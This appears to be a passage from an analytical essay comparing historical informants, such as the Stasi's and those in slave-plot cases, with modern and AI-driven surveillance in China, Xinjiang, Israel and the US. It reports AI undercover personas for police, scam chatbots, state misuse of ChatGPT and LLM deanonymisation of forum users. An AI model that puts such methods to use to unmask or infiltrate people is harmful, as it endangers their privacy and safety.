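East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, had about 189,000 informants by 1989, one for every 90 or so citizens, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. "Unofficial collaborators" was the Stasi's name for its informants. The figure comes from the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, whose study raised an earlier estimate of 174,000, as DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported. Another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, questioned the new figure in 2013. It may count some people twice who had more than one cover name, and the Stasi's lists included people who never reported anything. The total also includes some informants who worked for foreign intelligence. The Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, assigns 173,000 to domestic security units.

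The Stasi also opened letters and tapped telephones. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) puts the number of bugged telephone conversations at two million. But most East German households had no telephone, and people who suspected that the Stasi was listening could save sensitive conversations for a walk or the kitchen table. Informants could take part in those conversations. They joined opposition groups and passed on intimate details about colleagues, friends and fellow pupils.

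Informants could also act on what they learned. The archive describes their part in "psychic demolition", the Stasi's campaigns to destroy a target's friendships, reputation and career. Officers spread stories with enough truth to be believed. A wiretap might supply the true part, but the story did more damage if it came from someone the target's friends trusted.

Stasi officers chose whom to approach and generally turned volunteers away, according to Lichter and colleagues, whereas Charleston's officials had to wait for an informant like Peter Prioleau to come forward. Turning volunteers away made sense if officers suspected them of having a grudge or working for the other side. Lichter and colleagues say that officers compelled people only in very rare cases, but the archive lists fear of reprisals among informants' motives, along with conviction, a sense of duty and hopes of advancement.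 Both could be right, since a person might be afraid to refuse an officer who had made no threat.

### What the informants cost East Germany

Lichter and fellow economists studied the long-run effects of Stasi spying on East Germans. Although East Germany was highly centralised, each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory, so similar counties on either side of a district border could have very different numbers of informants. The economists compared these neighbours because the Stasi may have recruited more people in places that were already unusual, which would have distorted a simple comparison of heavily spied-on counties with others. They also predicted each county's share of informants from the average in the rest of its district, so that conditions in the county itself would not drive the result.

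They measured the share of each county's population who worked as operative informants between 1980 and 1988, leaving out people who only helped with logistics. The share averaged 0.38 percent and ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent. At the average share, a county of 50,000 people would have had about 190 informants, and a county of the same size one standard deviation above the average would have had about 70 more. The economists matched these figures to a household survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990, using the county where each person had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

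One standard deviation more spying lowered people's trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation and raised their willingness to retaliate by 0.18. It also cut their income by 84 euros a month and raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from heavily spied-on counties took less interest in politics and were less likely to become self-employed. The effects on trust appeared before the economic ones, as would be expected if distrust caused some of the losses.

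The design is careful, but it works only if the districts did not differ in other ways that mattered at their borders. The effects were larger where the counties on both sides had belonged to the same province before the war, which makes older cultural differences an unlikely explanation. But the economists treat the number of informants as a stand-in for the whole Stasi, so some of the harm may have come from arrests or wiretaps. They also measured how spying affected the people under it, not what the Stasi learned. It is hard to say how much the informants helped keep the government in power before 1989, and they did not save it that year, when protesters occupied Stasi offices across the country.

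The results give a ruler a reason to prefer machines to informants if machines can do the job. The political scientist Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt* that dictatorships now seldom use in-person surveillance on the Stasi's scale because it damages trust and growth, and because a large force of agents can threaten the ruler. The number of informants in China, the obvious place to test this claim, suggests otherwise.

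### Pei's count of China's informants

China has about 16 million citizen informants, according to WBUR (2024), which interviewed the political scientist Minxin Pei. Pei's *The Sentinel State* (2024) describes Chinese surveillance as "above all a labor-intensive project". In Cheung's (2024) summary of his argument, the party's control depends more on people than on facial recognition and GPS tracking. Lack of money for equipment does not explain this, since China's spending on domestic security rose twenty-four-fold between 1991 and 2020, according to WBUR.

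Pei told The Diplomat (2024) that China's formal security agencies are small for the country's size, with about two million uniformed police and probably about 100,000 agents in the police bureau responsible for domestic security. The table compares these figures with East Germany's and gives ratios calculated from them, using a Chinese population of 1.4 billion.

| | East Germany, 1989 | China, Pei's estimates |
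|---|---|---|
| Informants | 189,000 | 16 million |
| Citizens per informant | About 90 | About 90 |
| Full-time secret police | 91,000 | About 100,000 |
| Informants per secret police officer | About 2 | About 160 |

The two countries have almost the same proportion of informants, but this may be partly a coincidence, since the two counts probably define an informant differently. The number of informants per officer, in the last row, is more revealing, even though many Stasi officers ran no informants and China has a separate ministry for state security. No officer could regularly meet 160 people in secret, the way Stasi officers met their informants. So most Chinese informants must either answer to someone else, such as an ordinary policeman or a local official, or report only occasionally. They may be more like neighbours who pass on gossip than the people the Stasi planted in opposition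 groups.

Pei gives two reasons why the party keeps informants. It reaches further into society and the economy than other governments do, so it has enough leverage over ordinary people to recruit a vast network, mostly of volunteers. He also thinks that combining labour-intensive tactics with technology works better than either alone, especially against the people and places that the police watch most closely. In China Leadership Monitor, he argues that a government buying Chinese equipment will see more than before, but will not match China's level of surveillance without a party like China's.

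Pei's figures are good evidence that the party kept its informants as it bought cameras, but weaker evidence that it needs them, because a count of informants does not show what they found out. Volunteers cost little, and the party might keep them out of habit or because informing ties people to it.

### Neighbourhood agents in Shaanxi

*Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) describes other people who work beside the cameras. During fieldwork in Shaanxi Province in 2023, Guo met neighbourhood agents. Local governments recruit them through public notices, and they patrol in red armbands or vests. They collect much of the same information as informants, but they are not informants in the strict sense because everyone can see who they are. They visit people whom the police consider a threat to stability, such as released prisoners and former protesters, record who moves in and out, and try to settle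 complaints.

Many neighbourhoods score the agents out of ten each month. An agent loses one point for neglecting visits or records, and two to five for letting a complaint grow into collective action. The agents are not formal government employees, so these points affect their pay and jobs.

Guo's statistical analysis found that places with more cameras and places with more agents both had fewer protests, but that only the agents made it less likely that a complaint would turn into unrest. That is plausible, since an agent, unlike a camera, can promise a resident that somebody will fix the problem, or warn the resident to drop it. The finding is not conclusive, because local governments choose where to put agents, and her essay does not give the size of the effect. Agents who lose pay over unrest also have a reason to hide it.

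### Golden Shield and the arrests that followed

Xu's study comes closer to testing what technology changes. In 1998 China's Ministry of Public Security began the Golden Shield Project, which linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

About 40 of China's prefectures, which are groups of counties, had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending on police, prosecutors and courts changed in each group, using records from about 2,860 counties for 1994 to 2007. If E is average spending in the early counties and L is average spending in the late ones, the effect of the system is

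(E after − E before) − (L after − L before)

The second bracket removes any increase in spending that would have happened anyway, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Spending rose 11.6 percent more in the early counties. A second method, which allows for past spending having influenced which counties got the system first, gave 3.6 percent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Neither includes most of the equipment's cost, because the central government paid for it. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the early counties, which fits his argument that a government able to find its opponents has less need to buy the public's goodwill.

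To study political prisoners, Xu used a later phase that installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties by 2012. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the other counties, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. Xu describes this as almost doubling the number, but his estimate is closer to a three-quarters increase. The result held when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. By 2017 the gap had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. The other counties may also have installed cameras, since the pilots were meant to show them how the cameras worked.

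Xu's results don't show that digital surveillance "relies less on human agents", as he concludes. He has no data on informants, and the clearest effect of the new system was that local governments spent more on the institutions that employ police and hold trials. A list of suspects creates work for the people who have to follow, question and detain them.

### Facial recognition and police hiring

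Evidence that AI surveillance substitutes for informants comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. After local unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition contracts rose by 0.2 of a standard deviation in the next quarter.

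Local conditions could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists ran a second analysis that used only unrest resulting from the weather. Thunder or rain can change whether people protest on a given day, but should not otherwise affect what a police department buys several months later. The effect was larger with this method, between 0.35 and 0.38.

Weather that normally encouraged unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result is probably not just due to those prefectures being richer or better run. Police agencies that bought more of the technology also hired fewer officers afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

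This suggests that software replaced some police work, but an officer on patrol does a different job from an informant. Facial recognition can identify the people at a protest, and fear of being identified may keep others at home, but the technology cannot reveal what two friends said about a protest that has not happened. Beraja and colleagues say that their results don't mean that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

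Their findings seem to conflict with Guo's, since Guo found that cameras did not stop complaints from growing into unrest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper of August 2026, argues that earlier studies disagree partly because they treat different technologies as one. Visible cameras make people more careful about what they do and where, while facial recognition lets the authorities find organisers before a protest grows. The deterrent effect may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, find that monitoring makes people more likely to obey everyday rules, but that this effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk of disobeying.

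### Xinjiang

The closest recent parallel to the surveillance of enslaved people is in Xinjiang, in the far west of China, where the government has closely watched a subject population. Most Uyghurs, the region's largest ethnic group, are Muslims who speak a Turkic language that few Han Chinese officials know. The comparison with slavery is limited, since the state did not own Uyghurs as property and Han Chinese made up about 42 percent of the region's population in the 2020 census, a far larger share than whites had on Antigua. But from 2017 the authorities held Uyghurs and other Muslims, a million or more by many estimates, in camps without trial.

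The police used a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help choose whom to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the phone app that officials used with it. The app prompted officials to record details about each person, including height and car colour, and let them report anything they found suspicious. When the platform flagged someone for using an unusual amount of electricity or a phone registered to another person, the app assigned an official to find out why.

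People supplied much of the platform's data. Officials visited homes, sometimes staying with families, and asked about religion, travel and relatives abroad. The app prompted them to note whether a person avoided the neighbours or seldom used the front door, details an official would most easily learn from those neighbours. Local authorities also put households into groups, often of ten, and expected members to watch and report on one another. Checkpoints added identity and face scans, and some had machines that collected identifying information from phones without the owners' knowledge.

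In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked police documents that show the platform's results for one week of June 2017. The platform listed 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps, detained another 706 on criminal charges, and either dealt with the other 8,000 or so in other ways or could not find them. Most people on the list ended up in custody, but officials still had to act on it.

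The Charleston courts had asked whether a man had joined a plot, whereas the Xinjiang police asked whether someone resembled the kind of person they feared. Software can answer the second question much more easily, but it is a much worse test of guilt. A neighbour's malicious remark could enter the record along with a checkpoint scan, and an official reading the result might not know which of the two had put the person on the list.

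Xinjiang hired more people as it built this system. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policy towards minorities, found that the regional government advertised tens of thousands of extra police and security jobs in 2016 and 2017. Neither of the main quantitative studies covers this period in Xinjiang well. Xu's spending data end in 2007, and Beraja and colleagues' main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which made up almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's police AI contracts.

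It is much less clear how the system works in 2026. The leaked records date from before 2020, and foreign researchers and reporters can rarely work freely in the region. Associated Press reporters who went there in 2021 found that many checkpoints and much of the razor wire had gone, though people were still afraid. Cameras may have replaced guards, or the camps and prisons may have frightened people so badly that the government needed fewer cameras and guards.

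### Substitutes or complements

A government might keep both informants and machines, whether the machines partly substitute for informants or make them more valuable. Suppose, to use invented figures, that informants alone would uncover 40 percent of plots and machines alone 30 percent. If the two worked independently, together they would uncover 58 percent. Informants would then add 28 percentage points, less than the 40 they would add without machines, but a worried ruler would probably still want them. If the machines also helped officers place informants near the right people, the two together might uncover 80 percent, and informants would add 50 points, more than the 40 they would add without machines.

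The Chinese evidence favours the second case, though more strongly for police and neighbourhood officials than for informants. The ticket alerts and the Xinjiang app directed officials to particular people, and in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe digital technology merging with grassroots organisations. However, police hiring fell after facial-recognition purchases, which is evidence against the second case. Pei's count, the main evidence on informants, shows that China had a great many of them after two decades of building databases. No study cited here tracks informant numbers in the same places before and after new equipment arrived.

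Comparing counties that adopted facial recognition at different times could help show whether it replaces informants or complements them. If early adopters then cut their informants faster than other counties, and unrest did not begin to surprise the police more often, that would be strong evidence of replacement. If they kept their informants, and officers increasingly assigned them to people the software had flagged, the technology more likely complements informants. A rise in both informants and equipment would prove little, because a richer or more frightened government can buy more of everything.

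The existing studies also cover older technology. Xu's data end in 2017 and the unrest data in 2020, before software could interpret ordinary conversation well enough to sort through large amounts of it. Even if cameras and databases did not replace informants in those years, newer systems might.

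## Which of an informant's tasks AI surveillance can do

Scipio did six jobs for the whites of Camden in 1816. He was present when the plotters talked, understood what they meant, judged that they were serious and decided to report them. He then went back among them as a planted informant and later testified in court. Software may do some of these jobs well and others badly, so we need to ask of each job whether software can replace the informant.

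Unlike the cameras and databases in the studies of China, large language models (programs that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text) can follow ordinary conversation. Most evidence on these newer systems comes from leaks, laboratory tests and companies' own reports, and companies that sell surveillance have a reason to overstate what it can do.

### Being present

Anna learned of the Barbados plot in 1675 because she happened to be in the garden. An agency that records a whole telephone network doesn't need that luck, as long as people talk by phone. Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the military, once kept the calls of only tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. After moving to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, it stored millions of calls a day from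 much of the Palestinian population, usually keeping the audio for about a month. Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025) quotes the unit's phrase for this in its headline, "a million calls an hour". Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’* reports that the unit captured more than 200 million hours of audio between 2022 and July 2025. It would take 10,000 people, each listening for 2,000 hours a year, ten years to hear it all.

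These accounts come from one investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied partly on unnamed sources. Microsoft said its own review found evidence for "elements of the Guardian's reporting" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2025). Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* in September that Microsoft had ended the unit's access to the technology.

Human Rights Watch relays reports that Israeli authorities also used the recordings to blackmail people in the West Bank. Blackmail is one way to recruit an informant, so mass recording could produce informants as well as replace them.

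American police have recorded more of public life, though mostly without sound. Hundreds of police departments run real-time crime centres, where officers watch feeds from cameras, drones and licence-plate readers, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026). Just over 100 agencies used Fusus, which combines these feeds, in 2024, and its maker says the number has more than doubled since. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told NPR that the effort of following people or staking out a house once limited whom police watched. Cameras can show that two people met, but usually not what they said. Guariglia (2026) writes on Techdirt that Flock Safety, which makes plate readers, began a trial of street microphones that listened for signs of human distress, and dropped it in July 2026 after criticism.

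### Understanding the language and the code

Antigua's planters and Xinjiang's officials had trouble understanding the people they watched, but software can now transcribe more languages than any police force could hire speakers for. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents speech-recognition models from Meta that transcribe more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no such system had covered before.

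Of the languages, 249 had more than 50 hours of transcribed speech for training, 881 had 10 to 50 hours, and 549 had less than 10. The models got fewer than 5 percent of characters wrong in about 1,000 of the languages with at least 10 hours, or nine out of ten. If errors fell at random, a 5 percent rate would put a mistake in almost a quarter of five-letter words, but errors cluster, so fewer words are affected. Test recordings in small languages are also often of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than a muttered conversation in a market. A ruler who fears a small minority is more likely to need one of the 549 languages with the least training data.

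Translating a language is harder than transcribing it, but chatbots already translate some major languages well enough for criminals to rely on them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fraud ring, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers.

Coded language is harder for software to detect. Gabriel's recruiters asked men to join a "free mason society", and a program searching for words like "revolt" would have missed them. A language model that reads the surrounding conversation might notice that the society was trying to get many swords. But plotters who suspect that software is reading their messages can agree on new words in person. An informant inside the group learns these words because the plotters have to explain them to him, while the software has to work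 them out from context each time.

### Telling serious talk from idle talk

OpenAI checks ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user is planning violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags suspicious chats, and trained staff then read them in context because software may miss "intent or nuance".

Even human reviewers can find it hard to judge whether a threat is real. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees read the messages and disagreed about whether she was a real threat, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police because it saw no credible or imminent plan, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting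 suspect months ago*. Canadian police say she killed eight people in February 2026, six of them in an attack on a school in Tumbler Ridge.

Staff also debated whether to report a teenager in Texas who had ChatGPT role-play the shooting of his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him either, and its employees know of no violence by him since, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. From these descriptions, the Texas chats seem at least as alarming as the Canadian ones.

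An informant often has better evidence because he knows the person. George Wilson had led Rolla Bennett's Methodist class for some time when Bennett told him about the Charleston rising, and Wilson could watch Bennett's face and argue with him. Software can keep records for longer than Wilson could remember and run without rest, but it usually has only the person's words to go on.

Securus Technologies, an American prison telephone company, trained a model on years of prisoners' calls, and its president says the model can spot when crimes "are being thought about or contemplated", according to Scripps News. Prison Phone Justice points out that prisoners know their calls are recorded but probably don't know that the calls could train a model. Neither account gives an error rate, so it is unclear how often the model mistakes anger or boasting for a plan.

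Before language models, mass data collection had a poor record. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency could show Congress only one success from its bulk programme, the discovery of an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Ball, a journalist who reported on the agency's leaked files, argues that it collected more than it could analyse and that AI now solves this problem. The rarity of plotters probably explains the poor record at least as much, and better analysis only partly overcomes that.

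### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that 50 people in a population of 100,000 are planning a revolt. Software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else. It then flags 45 plotters and

f × 99,950

innocent people. If the false-alarm rate, f, is 0.1 percent, the software flags about 100 innocent people, and 31 percent of the people on its list are plotters. If f is 1 percent, it flags about 1,000 innocent people, and only 4 percent are plotters. Police who arrested everyone on that second list would take 22 innocent people for each plotter.

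A long list doesn't prove that there is a plot. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the software flags about 1,045 people if the plot exists and about 1,000 if it doesn't, and chance alone could easily move either total by 30. An official who already believed in the plot would have about 1,000 innocent suspects to question, and the Charleston and Barbados cases showed that frightened suspects will make false confessions. Repeated searches would also add names to the list. If the software searched every month and wrongly flagged a new random 0.1 percent of innocent people each time, it would flag about 1,190 different innocent people in a year.

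A second source can help a great deal. Suppose another system looks at different evidence and also catches 90 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If police act only on people both systems flag, they are left with about 40 plotters and 10 innocent people. But this works only if the systems make unrelated mistakes, because two programs that both react to angry messages will flag the same angry people. The last row of the table assumes that the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms.

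| Method | Plotters flagged | Innocents flagged | Plotters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, 0.1% false alarms | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| One system, 1% false alarms | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Two independent systems, 1% each | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Two systems with overlapping mistakes | 40 | 500 | 7% |

An informant can be the second source. Suppose an unprompted report is ten times as likely when a person is a plotter as when he isn't. If the less accurate system has already flagged someone, such a report raises the probability that he is a plotter from 4 percent to 31 percent. This holds only if the informant did not influence the flag. If a neighbour's remark had put someone on the Xinjiang police's list, officials who checked it by asking the same neighbour would still have had only one source.

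The false-alarm rates of systems in use are mostly unknown, and police practice can hide them. The American Civil Liberties Union reported in October 2026 that officers were stopping drivers because software had flagged their travel as suspicious. One woman said an officer had stopped her on a cross-country trip for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over*. In some cases officers concealed the real reason for the stop, and nobody can count a false alarm that has been written up as a traffic violation. New York's transit authority has also discussed software that would send an alert when someone behaved irrationally, according to The Marshall Project (2025). In a city of millions, many harmless people would set it off.

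### Deciding to report

Peter Prioleau asked a free friend what to do about the Charleston plot, whereas OpenAI's staff follow company rules when deciding what to report. They notify the police when a chat shows an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the company has said that a user need not have mentioned a target, a method and a time. It would have reported Van Rootselaar under the changed rules, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

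OpenAI's reports to law enforcement have risen sharply. The company had been making about 15 to 30 a year, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Mint. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo 2026) reports more than 200 between July and September 2026, a yearly rate of about 800, which is more than 25 times the old one. Rijo notes that the company published no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many reports led to arrests. Most of the rise probably comes from the looser rule and closer attention, since users are unlikely to have become that much more dangerous.

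OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that it has hundreds of millions of users, so even 200 users reported that quarter is a tiny number. If it had 400 million users, that would be one in two million. Reporting 0.1 percent of them would have meant 400,000 reports to the police.

OpenAI reports far more child abuse material, and sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such cases between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Software can often recognise an image of abuse, which is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a description of a killing may come from someone writing a novel.

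The people who decide whether to report also face pressure. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and the provincial government followed in September. Jung (2026), a South Korean lawyer, argues in the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that a company that screens chats may carry more responsibility than one that never looks. If courts agree, companies will have a reason either to report more doubtful cases or to stop screening. Someone who had heard about a slave plot similarly risked being held responsible for keeping quiet.

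### Staying inside the group

A planted informant has to keep the plotters' trust while getting them to talk. Massive Blue, a New York company, sells police a system called Overwatch, in which AI-generated personas chat with suspects by text and on social media. Police records and the company's marketing mention suspected traffickers, "radicalized" activists and "college protesters" as people the personas could engage, according to 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*. Liberty Nation, quoting Wired, reports that Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for up to 50 personas. After six months and nearly half a million dollars, the county sheriff had made no arrests and was following one lead in an arson case, according to Criminal Legal News. Nobody has published evidence that the personas won anyone's trust, though the lack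 of arrests does not prove that they failed to.

Online fraud provides better evidence that automated personas can hold a conversation. The fraud ring that OpenAI traced to Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted them and asked what kind of woman they wanted. Staff and software then continued the conversation together until a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write his messages, pressed the men to pay. Judging by the scammers' own messages, which OpenAI could not verify, they may have been dealing with hundreds of men at a time.

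These men wanted company and had no reason to expect police, whereas plotters do expect them. Charleston's recruiters approached friends and relatives, and a persona has no friends or relatives to vouch for it and can't meet anyone in person. It would have a better chance in a large online group that admits strangers. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of automated accounts, each with months of posts, that gain entry to the private chat groups where protesters organise. He says all the necessary technology already exists. That may be true of the individual parts, but his scenario is hypothetical.

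Opening fake accounts is clearly much easier than getting anyone to listen to them, as a Chinese operation shows. In 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help editing reports on campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians. OpenAI concludes that these campaigns involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. One campaign attacked the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. According to the user, social media companies removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, and the most popular image that investigators found on one art-sharing site had 108 views. The operators wanted to spread messages rather than join conspiracies, so this is only indirect evidence about whether fake accounts could win conspirators' trust.

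Another group linked to China used AI to look for human sources. The group claimed in its marketing material that it ran fake social media campaigns "designed to recruit intelligence sources", and GBH (2025) reports that its online activity matched this claim. Software that finds and approaches possible recruits could increase the number of informants.

An automated persona might also create the offence it reports. Liberty Nation lists an "external recruiter for protests" among the Overwatch personas. If someone agrees to a plan that the software suggested, police learn little about what he would have done otherwise. The same doubt applies to Camden, because nobody recorded what Scipio said to the plotters during his two weeks among them.

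### Naming people and testifying

In Charleston, coerced witnesses named most of the accused. Software can do part of this work in online groups by matching anonymous accounts to real names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then let an AI agent search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, and misidentified 25. In nearly all the other cases it gave no answer.

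The researchers also built a larger system that picks out personal details from a user's posts, finds similar profiles and carefully compares the closest ones. This last step mattered most. When they required 99 percent of identifications to be correct, the system identified 4.4 percent of people without the careful comparison and 45.1 percent with it. A second look at the same evidence can therefore help when the evidence contains the answer, as it may for a person's employer or home town. It would help less in judging whether someone means what he says.

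Lermen and colleagues' subjects were easy targets because they had published links to their real names, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may overstate success against people who are hiding. In a harder test, which matched the same Reddit users across different film communities, the system found only 2.8 percent of them at the 99 percent standard. The agent also identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers had to check those matches by hand.

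A ruler would most want such a tool for finding rare targets. The researchers estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find at least 9 percent of the matches, with 90 percent of its identifications correct. If software could pick out plotters equally well, it would find four or five of the 50, which might be enough to start an inquiry. But the estimate is uncertain, because that accuracy would require the system to wrongly name only about one unmatched account in a million, and the researchers tested it on 5,000. A system that made no mistakes in 5,000 attempts could still have an error rate of about 0.06 percent. At that rate, fewer than 2 percent of its identifications would be correct.

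Call records and messages also show who knows whom. If each person has 50 regular contacts, a search two steps out from one suspect can reach 2,500 people, nearly all of them innocent. A map centred on Monday Gell's harness shop in Charleston would have included plotters, men who came to hear the news and customers. A more targeted proposal would have compared transport bookings with police records to give warning when "high-risk" Uyghurs travelled. A ChatGPT user who was probably connected to a government asked for help with it, and OpenAI banned the user. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at the company, told CNN that Chinese officials hoped AI would make existing surveillance "a little bit better", according to Firstpost.

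A recording has one advantage over the testimony of Gell or Charles Drayton, who were trying to save their lives. An accurate recording would have settled whether Joe LaRoche said "the Legislature" or "Congress". But a recording can still mislead a court that gets only part of it. In 2026 Brazilian police arrested a farmer they accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over his questions without ChatGPT's replies, according to reports that Rijo relays. The replies could show whether he was planning a crime or playing out a story.

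Facial recognition software produces a match but no account of what the person did. A Tennessee woman spent about five months in jail after police used it to link her to crimes in a state she says she has never visited. Criminal Legal News asks whether police will tell courts when an AI persona produced a lead. A defendant who doesn't know that software led police to him is worse off than the Charleston prisoners who faced secret witnesses, because he can't challenge it at all.

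### What it costs

AI surveillance is cheapest at the task informants did least efficiently, which was going through large amounts of ordinary talk. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each person their agent searched for. At that price, searching for 100,000 people would cost $100,000 to $400,000. They say the same work could take a human investigator hours. At two hours a person, 100 investigators would need a working year to search for that many people.

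Checking the results costs more than the software. If police spent 20 hours on each person flagged, the more accurate system in the table would create about 2,900 hours of work and the less accurate one about 20,900, enough to keep ten officers busy for a year. A ruler would therefore save more by reducing false alarms than by buying cheaper software.

The apparently low price of automated personas is also hard to judge without knowing what they found. Pinal County's contract came to $7,200 for each of the 50 personas. South Carolina could judge the value of Scipio's information when it paid for his freedom, because he had already named the plotters.

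### Talk that escapes recording

Most of these systems can't monitor two people who leave their phones at home and go for a walk, a precaution already familiar to East Germans who suspected a wiretap. Software might treat a silent phone as suspicious, but many innocent people let their batteries run down. Plotters who avoid devices still have to recruit face to face, as Gabriel's men did, which takes longer and limits how far they can reach. Surveillance could therefore keep a plot small even if it never picked up the plotters' conversations.

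Wearable devices may close part of this gap. Meta sold 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, and Norway wants to temporarily ban them in public places such as parks and museums because of hidden recording, according to Cybernews' *FBI wants Flock access, Claude’s a snitch, and AI sets food prices*. A guest wearing a pair could record a dinner conversation. But somebody would have to wear them into the room, and careful plotters could ask him to take them off.

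Neither software nor an informant can report an intention that nobody has expressed. Even Nat Turner had to tell a few men, but someone who plans to act alone need not tell anyone. Chatbot logs may reveal more about such a person than an informant could, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. Van Rootselaar described her violent ideas to ChatGPT at length. OpenAI banned her, but she opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the shooting. People who know that OpenAI reports such chats to the police can also keep their plans out of ChatGPT.

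## Whom a ruler with AI surveillance still depends on

If software could do most of what Scipio did at Camden, from hearing the plotters to naming them, a ruler would no longer need informants among the people he ruled. He would still need engineers to build and repair the system, companies to supply models and data, analysts to read the results, and police to make arrests. He would also need the people he watched to keep carrying phones or living near cameras.

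A slaveholder needed only one person out of hundreds to talk, while a ruler with a surveillance system needs most of his staff to do their jobs every day. But he can choose and pay his staff, and easily replace any who resign. They also usually come from outside the group they watch, so few of them will be protecting a relative or friend.

An analyst who copies the files and gives them to a newspaper is a bigger problem, because he can expose the whole system, much as one recruit could expose a plot. The earlier formula for a plot's secrecy also applies to the people who run surveillance. The table gives the resulting chance that nobody leaks in ten years, where p is each person's monthly chance of leaking. Both values of p are invented and well below the 0.1% in the plotters' example.

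| Staff with access | p = 0.001% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 55% |
| 500 | 55% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | Almost zero |

On these figures, a ruler who wants to keep his surveillance secret has a strong reason to replace staff with software. Some rulers care less about secrecy. The Xinjiang police, for example, wanted people to notice the checkpoints. A leak does the most damage when it reaches someone who can act on it, such as a court, a foreign supplier or people who did not know they were being monitored through their phones.

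### Analysts, police and the watched

Officials have to act on what the software flags, and some do not. In 2019 a member of China's political establishment gave the New York Times more than 400 pages of internal papers on Xinjiang. They describe Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county and built large camps there. The software had helped to fill the camps, but Wang released more than 7,000 detainees without permission, partly because he feared that mass detention would hurt the local economy and his own career. The party prosecuted him and made an example of him. In 2017 it also investigated more than 12,000 of its members in Xinjiang for failings in the "fight against separatism", over twenty times as many as the year before, which suggests that it worried about many others like him.

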